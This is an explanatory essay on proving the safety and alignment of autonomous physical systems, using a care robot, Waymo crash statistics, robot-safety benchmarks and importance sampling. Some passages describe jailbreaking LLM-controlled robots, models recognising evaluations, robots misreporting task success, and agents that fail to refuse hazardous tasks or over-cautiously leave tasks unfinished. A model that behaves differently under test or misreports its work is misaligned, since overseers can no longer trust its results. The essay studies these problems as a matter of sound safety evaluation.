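# Can alignment with human values be proven for autonomous physical systems, and what could "provably aligned" mean?

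## What does it take to prove something about a machine in the physical world?

An autonomous physical system is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses physical actions without a person approving each one. Self-driving cars, delivery drones and household robots are examples. Such a system is aligned when its behaviour fits the values of the people it affects, which requires much more than avoiding a list of accidents. Manufacturers and regulators mostly judge these machines by testing them. Computer scientists also use formal proof, a method they developed for programs. McCarthy (1989) reports in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* that Alan Turing proved a small program correct in 1948. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI systems in safety-critical roles should come with mathematical guarantees about their effects on the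 world.

Consider a care robot in the home of an elderly woman who lives alone. It has wheels, an arm and a distance sensor. It brings her meals, pills and post, and drives along a corridor where she also walks. Her family would like proof that it will behave well.

### The general form of a guarantee

A formal proof is a derivation, checkable by machine, that a specification follows from a model and stated assumptions. The specification is a precise statement of which behaviours count as acceptable. The model has to cover the robot's surroundings as well as its program, so it includes a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions change those surroundings. The general form is

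A ⇒ (S ∥ Env ⊨ φ)

In words: given assumptions A, system S running in environment Env satisfies specification φ, in every run that the model allows.

For example, let φ be "the robot never drives into an obstacle". Suppose the robot never exceeds 0.8 metres per second, reads its sensor every tenth of a second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. Between two readings it covers at most 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 metres. To stop from speed v with braking b it needs v²/(2b), which is 0.32 metres at full speed. The designers therefore program the robot to drive on only if the sensor shows at least 0.08 + 0.32 = 0.40 metres free, and otherwise to brake to a halt.

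The proof rests on an invariant, a condition that, once true, stays true whatever the system does next. Here the condition is that the free distance ahead is at least v²/2b, the distance the robot needs to stop. It holds when the robot sets off, because the rule requires 0.40 metres. If the robot drives on after a reading, it uses up at most 0.08 metres before the next one, and the remaining 0.32 metres is still enough to stop. While it brakes, the free distance and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so the condition still holds. The robot therefore always has room to stop and never hits the obstacle. This argument covers every possible starting distance, of which there are infinitely many.

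They also depend on A, which assumes that the obstacle stands still, the sensor reads accurately, and the brakes deliver their 1 metre per second squared on this floor. If spilled water halves the braking, the robot needs 0.64 metres to stop and hits a chair at roughly half a metre per second. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover this case because it assumes the braking available on a dry floor.

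Dalrymple and colleagues build their general scheme from the same parts: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier, a program that checks whether a system or a proposed action meets the specification in the world model. A guarantee is a proved statement about behaviour, together with the assumptions it needs. It may be absolute, as in the corridor, or probabilistic, such as a proved upper limit on the chance of a collision. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a weaker result, an estimate of such a limit that converges with more computation but whose error may be unknown when someone relies on it.

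Their definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where an exact model isn't possible, they recommend a sound over-approximation, a model that includes every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. For the corridor, the designers could drop the assumption that obstacles stand still and let a person move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The robot takes up to 0.9 seconds to react and stop, and the person could come 1.8 metres closer in that time. To be sure of stopping before the person reaches it, the robot may drive at full speed only when it has at least 2.2 metres clear, instead of 0.40. The guarantee now covers far more of what happens in a home, but the robot takes longer to deliver the tea. It is disputed whether anyone can build such models for open surroundings.

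### Correctness, safety and alignment

People who ask for a proof that the robot "works" may mean any of three things. Correctness means the program does what its designers specified. Safety means the machine causes none of the accidents on an agreed list, such as collisions, scalds and trapped fingers. Alignment means the machine acts as human values require.

McCarthy distinguished correctness from safety using the example of a program that clears aircraft to land. One specification relates the program's inputs to its outputs, for example that it clears an aircraft only after the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question about the program's text. Another specification is that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on whether the sensors and radio links work, the pilots obey, the aircraft are sound, and all aircraft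 in the area use the system. McCarthy held that safe landing becomes a mathematical question only within a mathematical theory of pilots and aircraft. For the care robot, "send the brake command whenever the reading falls below 0.40 metres" is a specification of the first kind, and "nobody gets hurt in the corridor" is one of the second.

A program's correctness does not determine whether the robot is safe. If the woman falls and lies on the floor below the sensor's beam, a correct program will still drive the robot into her. A programming error that makes the robot brake at 0.60 metres violates the specification but endangers no one. In a column that egdaylight quotes, Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents involving software, wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements", which are faults in the specification.

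Alignment is even harder to prove. A robot that never leaves its charging dock causes no collisions or scalds, but the woman gets no lunch. Suppose she refuses her morning pills because they make her dizzy. Her daughter, who pays for the robot, wants her to take them, and her doctor would like to hear about the dizziness. The robot could drop the subject, keep offering the pills or report the refusal, and none of these would appear on a list of accidents. How much risk is acceptable also depends on her values, since she may want the robot to hurry with her inhaler even if it bumps a door frame on the way.

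Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, asked whose intention a "correct" system is supposed to carry out. His example was a chain that runs from a people who want peace, through a president, a defence department, weapons designers and a computer company, to a technician who has to make a program respond to the difference between two volts and four on a wire. The robot has a shorter chain, from the woman through her daughter, the care agency and the manufacturer to a programmer working with a threshold of 0.40 metres. A proof about the threshold covers only the last link. Writing the first link as a φ is a separate difficulty, and it may not be possible.

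### Proof over all cases and evidence from some

The manufacturer could instead send the robot down corridors ten thousand times and count collisions. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles in the same operating conditions. "Probably" is a generous word here, because a car that fails on average once per million miles has about a 37 per cent chance of completing a million without a failure.

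The larger weakness is the assumption that conditions stay the same. Human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and the old record would then come from traffic that no longer exists. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which a system was tested or trained and those it later meets. For the robot, it might happen when the woman starts using a walking frame with thin legs that the sensor misses.

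Predicting untested cases from tested ones is riskier for software than for most machinery. An experienced motorist can take a short test drive and predict fairly well how the car will do on a steep hill. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, compares a computer system to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. No ordinary test programme would include that case. A proof covers it along with all the others, provided that the model used in the proof represents leaves under the car.

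That proviso is where testing has the advantage. A trial in a real corridor exposes the real robot to the real floor, including whatever the modellers never thought of. It does so for a finite number of trips, whereas the proof deals with every trip in a world that somebody wrote down. The two kinds of evidence also need each other, because the figure of 1 metre per second squared in the corridor proof came from measuring brakes. If φ holds whenever A holds, and A includes the claim that the model fits, then

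P(φ fails) ≤ P(A fails)

Residual risk is the probability or rate of harm that remains when the system is deployed. With the proof in place, all the residual risk of collision comes from the chance that its assumptions fail. If they fail on one trip in a thousand because the floor is wet, the inequality cannot guarantee a collision risk below one in a thousand trips.

### The objection that machines are not mathematics

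Computer scientists disagreed about how much such proofs could establish long before anyone proposed them for robots. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues listen to the proof, referee it, restate it in their own terms, use the result elsewhere and sometimes find an error. Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw. De Millo and his colleagues argued that nobody would read a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program, so it could not go through this process. They also predicted that a verifier would never output "VERIFIED" for any program of real size.

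The forecast has not held. Paulson describes seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware), as verified in all its functions. The argument about readers has also weakened. McCarthy replied that the plan had always been for computers to check these proofs, and that the checker is a single program that people can take great care over.

Two other points in the 1979 paper have held up better. First, a program is formal but what people want from it is informal, so no proof covers the step between them. Second, a programmer who sees "VERIFIED" still does not know the limits within which the program will work, or what happens beyond them. De Millo and colleagues feared that designers would respond to proofs by removing their backups, so that any failures would be massive. For example, the maker of the care robot might trust the stopping theorem and leave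 off the rubber bumper.

Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program verification* that algorithms are logical structures, which people can verify by deduction, but programs are causal models of those structures that run on physical machines. He concluded that, because deduction cannot guarantee what a physical thing will do, a completely reliable method for guaranteeing program performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

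Ten researchers, including Leveson, answered Fetzer in an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They called his target a straw man, saying that nobody in the field claimed an absolute guarantee about execution on hardware. Fetzer pointed to Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be found from its text by purely deductive reasoning. When the logician Jon Barwise repeated the quotation in a mathematics journal, a reader wrote in to say that Hoare had written of executing the program "in any given environment", and that those four words had been left out. Barwise replied that restoring them settles little, because "environment" can mean the actual surroundings or a mathematical object that represents them.

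Barwise (1989) set out the standard answer, which rests on that distinction, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. A theorem is proved about a model and applies to the machine only as far as the model fits it, and the evidence for that fit is usually empirical. He called mistaking the model for the machine the Fallacy of Identification, and argued that all applied mathematics depends on models in this way. De Millo and colleagues were right that no one can deduce logically that a bridge stands. Yet by the figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade, though better materials and inspection presumably helped too.

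So Fetzer was right about the absolute claim, but his argument does not rule out conditional proofs. His position was narrower than his critics thought. In his reply to the ten critics, he denied having called verification useless and accepted that a "relative" verification can apply to a physical system without being conclusive. Fetzer (1990) concluded that the question is how confident people need to be, and added that they cannot know without testing.

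Barwise's answer offers less assurance about a robot than about a program. Engineers understand computers well and model them faithfully, but a proof about the whole system also needs a model of its surroundings and its user. Barwise thought a user's beliefs, wishes and physical abilities were much harder to model than the solar system. For the care robot, the model would have to account for a woman who sometimes leaves her slippers in the corridor.

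In the debate over AI, one researcher has proposed renaming "provable safety" as "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means roughly "leaving aside". The longer name is more exact, and it suggests measuring progress by how far people shrink the list of assumptions.

A guarantee of this form can fail in three places. One is the model. In October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon, which the designers had not predicted. Smith used the case to argue that logic has a precise theory of how programs relate to models but none of how models relate to the world. Another is the specification. If φ doesn't mention lunch, the robot can satisfy every clause of it while the woman goes without lunch.

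Finally, the system as built may differ from the S in the proof. McCarthy's examples were a machine that breaks down, a manual that misdescribes it, a faulty compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) and a faulty proof checker. A robot can also have worn brake pads or a sensor that has been knocked out of position. Paulson reports that the seL4 developers still test their verified kernel. They check the code that the proof assumes is correct, the timing, how the kernel works with other software, and whether its interface is the one people intended.

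## How much can tests and benchmarks show?

Suppose the maker of the care robot sends it on n trips along corridors and it hits nothing. This is some evidence that the robot is safe, but a robot that sometimes hits things could also complete n trips without a collision by chance. A short calculation shows how high the robot's failure rate could still be.

### What a record without failures is worth

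Let p be the chance of a failure on one trip. Assume that p is the same on every trip and that the trips are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the next. The chance of n clean trips in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually stop believing in luck when the odds fall to one in twenty, so the highest believable p solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and therefore

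p ≈ 3/n

If a robot completes n tests without a failure, its maker can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one test series in twenty would have no failures. The same formula works for hours or miles. A million miles without a failure supports a claim of fewer than three failures per million miles, which is weaker than the one in a million that Dalrymple and colleagues suggested. If the robot fails once, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and after two failures it is about 6.3/n.

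A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. If the robot passes all 1,000 items in a benchmark, its failure rate could still be 0.3 per cent. If it makes 1,000 such decisions a day, like whether to hand over a hot cup or reverse while the woman is behind it, that rate means three failures a day. To show that the robot would fail less than once a year, the maker would need it to pass about 1.1 million items without a failure.

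If the trials are not independent, a test provides less evidence than even these figures suggest. Ten thousand trips down one corridor in the same afternoon light provide far less evidence than ten thousand trips in different homes, and a thousand benchmark items written from forty templates have a similar weakness.

### Failure rates too low to measure

Civil aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the same formula, showing that a machine meets this target takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand machines running day and night would need about 340 years to complete the test.

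Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and also examined two ways around it. The first is to extrapolate from how fast testers find and repair faults, but at such low failure rates this also takes far too long. The second is to have several teams write the same program and use the output most versions agree on. Multiplying the versions' failure rates to estimate the combined rate is valid only if the versions fail independently, and experiments had found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

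*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that an observer who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate λ, and then sees T hours without a failure, should give only even odds that the next T hours will also be failure-free. After those first T hours, each possible λ has a weight proportional to e^(−λT). Averaging the chance of surviving another T hours over those weights gives T/(T + T), or one half. Anyone who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must therefore either watch the system run for a billion hours without a failure or already have strong reasons to trust it, such as a very simple design.

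*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the formula to cars. The American road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving round the clock at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to do this. Methods that steer tests towards rare failures can shorten the testing, but they require further assumptions.

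### Waymo's driverless fleet

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since driven about that far. It reports 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel up to June 2026. At the end of 2025 the total was 170.7 million, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so the fleet then added an average of nearly 17 million miles a month.

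*Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, is the latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers and covers 127 million of these miles, up to September 2025. It counts crashes from the reports that operators must file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its human baseline combines 2023 crash and mileage data for the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with hourly traffic measurements. Time of day matters because robotaxis operate late at night, and human crash rates between midnight and four in the morning are two to six times the average. Human drivers who covered the same places and hours as Waymo's cars would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general driving population there.

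| Crashes in which | Scanlon and colleagues, 127 million miles | 95% confidence interval | Waymo, 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| anyone was injured | 82% fewer | 77–88% | 82% fewer |
| an airbag opened in any vehicle | 86% fewer | 80–93% | 82% fewer |
| anyone was seriously injured or killed | 90% fewer | 78–100% | 95% fewer |

The right-hand column comes from the company's own running count, which adjusts the human baseline for location but not for time of day. Both comparisons include crashes that were someone else's fault.

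Waymo's own researchers carried out the peer-reviewed study, so a second opinion is useful. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* in July 2026. Its researchers used federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, they found 68 per cent fewer crashes and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than among human drivers. They still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

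The human crash rate is the least certain part of the comparison, because people don't report about a third of injury crashes. Waymo corrects its injury baseline for this, but the size of the correction is uncertain. Without the correction, the baseline falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74 per cent lower.

The fleet's advantage also varies with the kind of crash. By June 2026 it had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. A robotaxi can more easily avoid pulling out in front of another vehicle than prevent one behind from hitting it.

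The evidence on deaths is much thinner. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistical test of fatal crashes alone. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo, none of them apparently the Waymo's fault. In San Francisco, an empty Waymo was involved in a pile-up. In Arizona, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road. In Dallas in August 2026, a car struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

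The Dallas crash came after the June count. If the other two are the only fatal crashes in those 271.3 million miles, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 2.7 per 100 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate for 2022 at about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, in the middle of that range. If we count only deaths that the robotaxi caused, of which there seem to be none, the 3/n formula gives a rate below about 1.1. But the American rate includes deaths regardless of who caused them, so comparing the two would favour the robotaxi.

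A national average is a crude benchmark because fatal crash rates vary widely between cities. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes on surface streets 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston. So the record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people, but it offers very little evidence yet about whether they kill fewer.

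The record also provides little information about other driverless cars. Companies have to report crashes to the regulator but not miles, and IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average human driver. The tests also found dangerous situations for the system that nobody had known about, and finding such faults takes far fewer miles than showing that a system has hardly any.

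### Benchmarks for robot safety

Home robots have no record on this scale, so their makers rely on benchmarks. Most of these measure whether a robot completes its task. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, point out that a robot can complete its task and still use an ability without permission or recover from a mistake in a dangerous way. Several newer benchmarks deal with safety directly.

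*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced ASIMOV, the best-known of these benchmarks. Its items are based on pictures of real scenes and hospital reports of injuries. Each item presents a situation and a possible action, and the model that controls the robot has to decide whether the action is undesirable. The score is the share of answers that agree with human judgements. The best score in the paper was 84.3 per cent, from a model given a written set of rules that were generated and refined automatically. Later that year, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor, ASIMOV-2.0, which adds generated images and videos in which a safe scene turns dangerous and covers the limits that a particular robot has to respect.

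Other suites test the model in a simulated home. SafeAgentBench (Yin and colleagues, 2024) has 750 tasks, many of them hazardous instructions that the agent should refuse. The most cautious agent refused only 10 per cent of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions. IS-Bench (Lu and colleagues, 2025) has 161 household scenarios and checks whether the agent takes the right precaution at the right moment, before or after the risky step. Prompting the models to reason about safety made them more careful, but they then often left the task unfinished.

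EmbodiedGovBench comes closer to testing alignment. Qin and colleagues propose measuring, among other things, whether a robot enters rooms or opens doors without permission, how quickly a person can override it, and whether it still follows its rules after an update. Entering the woman's bedroom uninvited would count as a failure for the care robot, even if it hurt nobody.

Newer models have since overtaken those that produced the 2024 and 2025 scores. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) reports that within weeks of the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, general-purpose models matched or beat specially trained robot controllers on many benchmarks. But those benchmarks mainly tested skill, and their results are hard to compare. On one, for example, teams gave the same model different action limits and different background knowledge about the tasks. A safety score from such a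 test would measure the model, software and rules together.

### Why a score does not carry over to deployment

The 3/n limit applies only to the population from which the testers drew their trials. Benchmark designers look for hazards, whereas most of a care robot's work is routine, such as carrying tea, so benchmark items are not a random sample of the situations it meets. A score of 84.3 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the robot would get 157 of its next 1,000 decisions wrong, and a perfect score wouldn't show that its failure rate at home is below 0.3 per cent.

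Adding more tests helps only if they check situations that earlier tests did not. In *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) note that language models can now write test scenarios in bulk, but that some scenarios contain objects in impossible arrangements and people often have to check them. A common measure of thoroughness, the share of a neural network's units that the tests activate, has little relation to how many faults the tests find. Zheng and colleagues prefer to measure which combinations of objects, movements and surroundings the tests have covered. Someone still has to list the objects, and the list may omit some that a robot will encounter, such as slippers in a corridor.

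Even a representative sample stops being representative when conditions change. Waymo's figures exclude freeways and come from cities with no appreciable snow. Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that driverless cars are probably much safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only "within the context of where the AVs are allowed to operate today". The first winter in a snowy city will be a new test that starts with almost no data.

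The formula also assumes that failures happen by chance, but an attacker can search for an input that causes a failure and then use it every time. A failure that ordinary use would produce once in a million requests then happens whenever the attacker wants. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey et al., 2024) presents an algorithm that finds wordings to get round the safety training of language models in robots. Tests using only ordinary requests would not have revealed this weakness. The algorithm often succeeded on every harmful task in the study, including on a commercial robot dog.

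A software update changes the machine that was tested, so strictly n goes back to zero unless someone can show that the change made nothing worse. To show a death rate below 1.34 per 100 million miles for a single version, Waymo would need to drive about 224 million miles without a death, which would take about thirteen months at its early 2026 pace. In practice, Waymo pools the miles from all its versions and evaluates each new version separately before release.

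That evaluation can go wrong. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because they sometimes drove past school buses with flashing red lights. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA says most of the incidents it knows of happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy, and it has opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing. Yet Waymo's serious-injury crash rate over 21 million miles in Austin is zero to two decimal places. Parents also want cars to wait for their children, which a crash rate doesn't measure.

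Many benchmarks also test what a model says rather than what it does. A model may answer correctly that nobody should put a plastic bowl on a hot hob and then put one there during a long cooking task. Its own account of what it has done can also be wrong, so a test that relies on that account can pass a robot that failed. Grid Robotics gives the example of a robot whose grasping program reports success while the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf.

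The last difficulty is that a machine may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Volkswagen deliberately programmed diesel cars to do this. Their software detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and switched the exhaust controls fully on, while on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed the road emissions.

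Language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have told them apart about 83 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent for human judges. The study shows that models can recognise tests, but not that they behave better when they do. But a simulated kitchen is easy to tell from a real one, and if a robot's model is more careful in simulation, trials without failures there are no evidence of its failure rate in a real home.

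### The case for operating data

Most of these objections are weaker against a large record from ordinary service. Waymo's miles come from the streets where its cars work, with rain, double-parked vans and drunk pedestrians. The outcomes measured are injuries and airbag deployments, so nobody has to grade a model's answers. Every mile counts toward the record, so a car that tried to behave well only when observed would have no unobserved miles. The record also covers the whole system, including dirty sensors and the remote staff who advise the cars in unusual situations.

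Such data can be the best available evidence about residual risk, and they probably are for injuries on the streets where Waymo operates. At human rates, the fleet would have had about 58 crashes with serious injuries or deaths by June 2026, and it had about 3. If the estimate of the human rate is even roughly right, chance cannot explain that gap. Unlike a conditional proof, the fleet's record measures how often people get hurt, whatever the cause.

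However, the evidence is available only after deployment, so somebody has to accept the risk of the first ten million miles. Waymo bases its decision to release software on a separate safety case, a structured argument with evidence, and uses the road record as a check afterwards. An average over past miles is also little help in estimating the risk of a fault that affects all the cars at once. Thousands of Waymos run the same software, so a bad update could introduce the same error into all of them, and the record may not include such an event.

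Applying this method to care robots would require companies to disclose how much their robots operate, which IIHS found most robotaxi companies do not do. Ten thousand robots working ten hours a day would collect 36.5 million hours in a year. If none of them scalded anyone, the rate of scalds would be below one in 12 million hours, which would satisfy most families. Hospitals record scalds, but no public body counts how often a robot presses pills on someone who has refused them, or how often someone in its care goes without lunch.

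## Can statistics be turned into a provable bound on harm?

Waymo could measure how often its cars hurt people only by putting them on the road. The maker of a care robot would like to know how often it will hurt people before the first one enters a home. A simulator can run millions of trips without endangering anyone, but it is hard to get from simulated trips to a proved statement about real ones. A 2025 proposal called provable probabilistic safety describes how to attempt such a proof. Designers choose an acceptable level of risk and then prove that the robot's risk is lower.

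### Residual risk as a formula

Let x be a scenario, one complete course of events. For the care robot it could be a single trip to the kitchen, including the furniture, the light and everything the woman does on the way. Let f(x) be 1 if the robot fails in that scenario and 0 if it doesn't. Scenarios occur with probabilities given by a distribution P, which depends on how the robot behaves and on how its surroundings behave. Residual risk is the average of f over all scenarios, each counted as often as it occurs:

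R = E[f(x)], with x drawn from P

Because f is always 0 or 1, R is the probability that a trip goes wrong. The designers have to prove that R < θ, where θ is the highest risk they will accept.

A proof over every scenario would show that f(x) = 0 for all x. Supporters of the probabilistic version think this is impractical for complex robots in open environments, because the computation grows too fast and the proof needs conservative models that can make a robot too cautious to be useful. Ordinary simulation testing gives only the average of f over the n scenarios tested. The probabilistic proposal would add a proven bound on how far that average can be from R.

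The right θ depends on the machine. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) puts the crash rate of average American drivers at about 1.9 per million miles, which is an obvious limit for a driverless car. For aircraft, θ would be aviation's limit of one in a billion hours. For a care robot that makes 1,000 decisions a day and is allowed to fail once a year, it would be about 2.7 in a million decisions. These limits are per mile, per hour and per decision, so a claim about R means little until someone specifies what counts as one scenario.

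Someone also has to define f. A scald is clearly a failure, but statistics can't determine whether f should be 1 when the robot offers pills a fourth time to someone who keeps refusing them, because that depends on values. A bruised shin and a broken hip also both give f = 1, so the designers would need a separate θ for each kind of harm.

### Proof for ordinary cases, statistics for the rest

The proposal divides the scenarios into two groups. Inside a chosen set Ω, the designers prove that the robot never fails. Outside it, they use statistics to limit the risk:

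f(x) = 0 for every x in Ω, and E[f(x), counting only x outside Ω] < θ

For the care robot, Ω might contain all trips on a dry floor past objects that stand still, which the stopping theorem covers. Suppose 99 per cent of trips are in Ω and θ is one in a million. The other 1 per cent may then fail up to once in 10,000 trips. By the 3/n rule, the maker can show this with 30,000 unusual trips without a failure, instead of 3 million trips of all kinds. It also needs about ten thousand trips in ordinary use to check the figure of 99 per cent.

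Choosing Ω is the first of the four problems the proposal leaves to its users. A larger Ω leaves less to bound statistically but is harder to verify. Designers can make verification easier by describing each scene with fewer variables, but they may leave out one that matters, such as the height of an object on the floor.

The other three problems concern errors in the statistical part. The maker wants R for the real robot in real homes, but has a finite number of runs of a simulated robot in simulated homes. Replacing the real homes with simulated ones changes the risk by some amount, replacing the real robot changes it again, and so does stopping after n runs. Adding the largest possible size of each change gives

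R ≤ (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) + Δ_runs + Δ_robot + Δ_homes

where the scenarios xᵢ come from outside Ω. If the right-hand side is below θ, so is R.

There are well-known formulas for Δ_runs, but not all of them give a guarantee. The usual one assumes that averages follow a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the spread of the results. If 10,000 runs produce no failures, the results have no spread, so the formula gives an error of zero, which can't be right. The 3/n rule avoids this problem, but its bound holds only with 95 per cent confidence.

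To limit Δ_robot, the maker can run the same trips with the real machine and compare the results. But real trials are slow, and the difference that matters may appear only in rare situations.

Δ_homes is the hardest to limit. It is at most the largest difference between an event's probability in the simulation and its probability in the real world. If θ is one in a million, that difference also has to be below one in a million for every event that could be a failure. To check how often something so rare happens in real homes, the maker would have to observe millions of real trips, which the simulation was supposed to make unnecessary. The inequality is correct, and its supporters have a research programme, but they accept that measuring these errors is an open problem and can't yet put numbers into the inequality for a robot in a home.

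Designers can also test an invariant statistically. They sample steps that begin in a set of safe states and check that each one ends there, instead of proving that the robot always stays in the set. If 30,000 sampled steps all end in the set, the chance of leaving it in one step is below one in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence. But the care robot takes ten steps a second, so it could still leave the set every 17 minutes on average. Leaving the set is often harmless, so a limit calculated this way can be far above the real risk of harm.

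### Importance sampling

Failures are so rare that most simulated trips are wasted. Suppose the robot is dangerous only when the woman steps out of the bathroom right in front of it. This happens on one trip in 100,000, and the robot hits her one time in ten, so R is one in a million. An estimate based on k collisions has a standard error of about 1/√k of its value, so reducing the error to 10 per cent requires 100 collisions and therefore 100 million simulated trips, nearly all of them down an empty corridor.

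Importance sampling makes the dangerous event common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) gives the procedure for driving. For the care robot it would go like this:

1. Choose a new distribution Q in which the woman steps out on one trip in ten.
2. Draw a scenario from Q and simulate the whole trip.
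3. If there is no collision, record 0. If there is one, record the weight P(x)/Q(x), which says how much rarer the scenario is in real life. Here it is 1/100,000 divided by 1/10, or 1/10,000.
4. Repeat, and average the recorded numbers over all the runs.

On average this gives the right answer, because Q cancels out:

Σ Q(x) × f(x) × P(x)/Q(x) = Σ P(x) × f(x) = R

The robot now hits her in 1 per cent of the runs, so 10,000 runs produce about 100 collisions. Each collision counts as 1/10,000, and averaging over the 10,000 runs gives an estimated collision probability of one in a million. The maker gets the same precision from a ten-thousandth of the runs.

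This saving applies only to dangers that the designers, or their software, know how to provoke. Suppose sunlight reflecting off her walking frame also makes the robot hit her on one trip in a million, and nobody has thought of it. Q doesn't make these reflections more common, so 10,000 runs have only about a 1 per cent chance of including such a collision. Ninety-nine times out of a hundred, the maker will report a risk of about one in a million with a standard error of 10 per cent, when the true risk is two in a million. The method is still right on average, because in the hundredth case the estimate jumps to about a hundred in a million, but a maker who runs the study once can't rely on that average.

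The maker would still need about 3 million ordinary trips to rule out unknown failures at that level. A proof about Ω is most useful here. If it rules out failures on 99 per cent of trips, the maker can draw every run from the remaining 1 per cent, where failures, including those nobody has thought of, turn up a hundred times as often as on ordinary trips.

### How much faster it made driving tests

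*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) used importance sampling to test self-driving software. Its program repeatedly adjusted the sampling distribution Q to make accidents more frequent in simulation. The importance weights also ranked the accidents by how likely each would be in ordinary traffic, so engineers could see which to deal with first.

Heavy traffic can make the weights vary enormously, because the weight of a run is the product of a ratio for every choice that Q has altered. If Q alters 50 choices and each ratio is either 2 or ½, the weights can range from about a quadrillionth to about a quadrillion, and a few runs then dominate the average. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by altering very few choices. Most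 of the simulated cars drive naturally most of the time, and a selected car makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in, only at critical moments. This works because crashes usually involve few vehicles. In 2018, about 91.5 per cent of fatal injuries in American road crashes occurred in crashes involving one or two vehicles.

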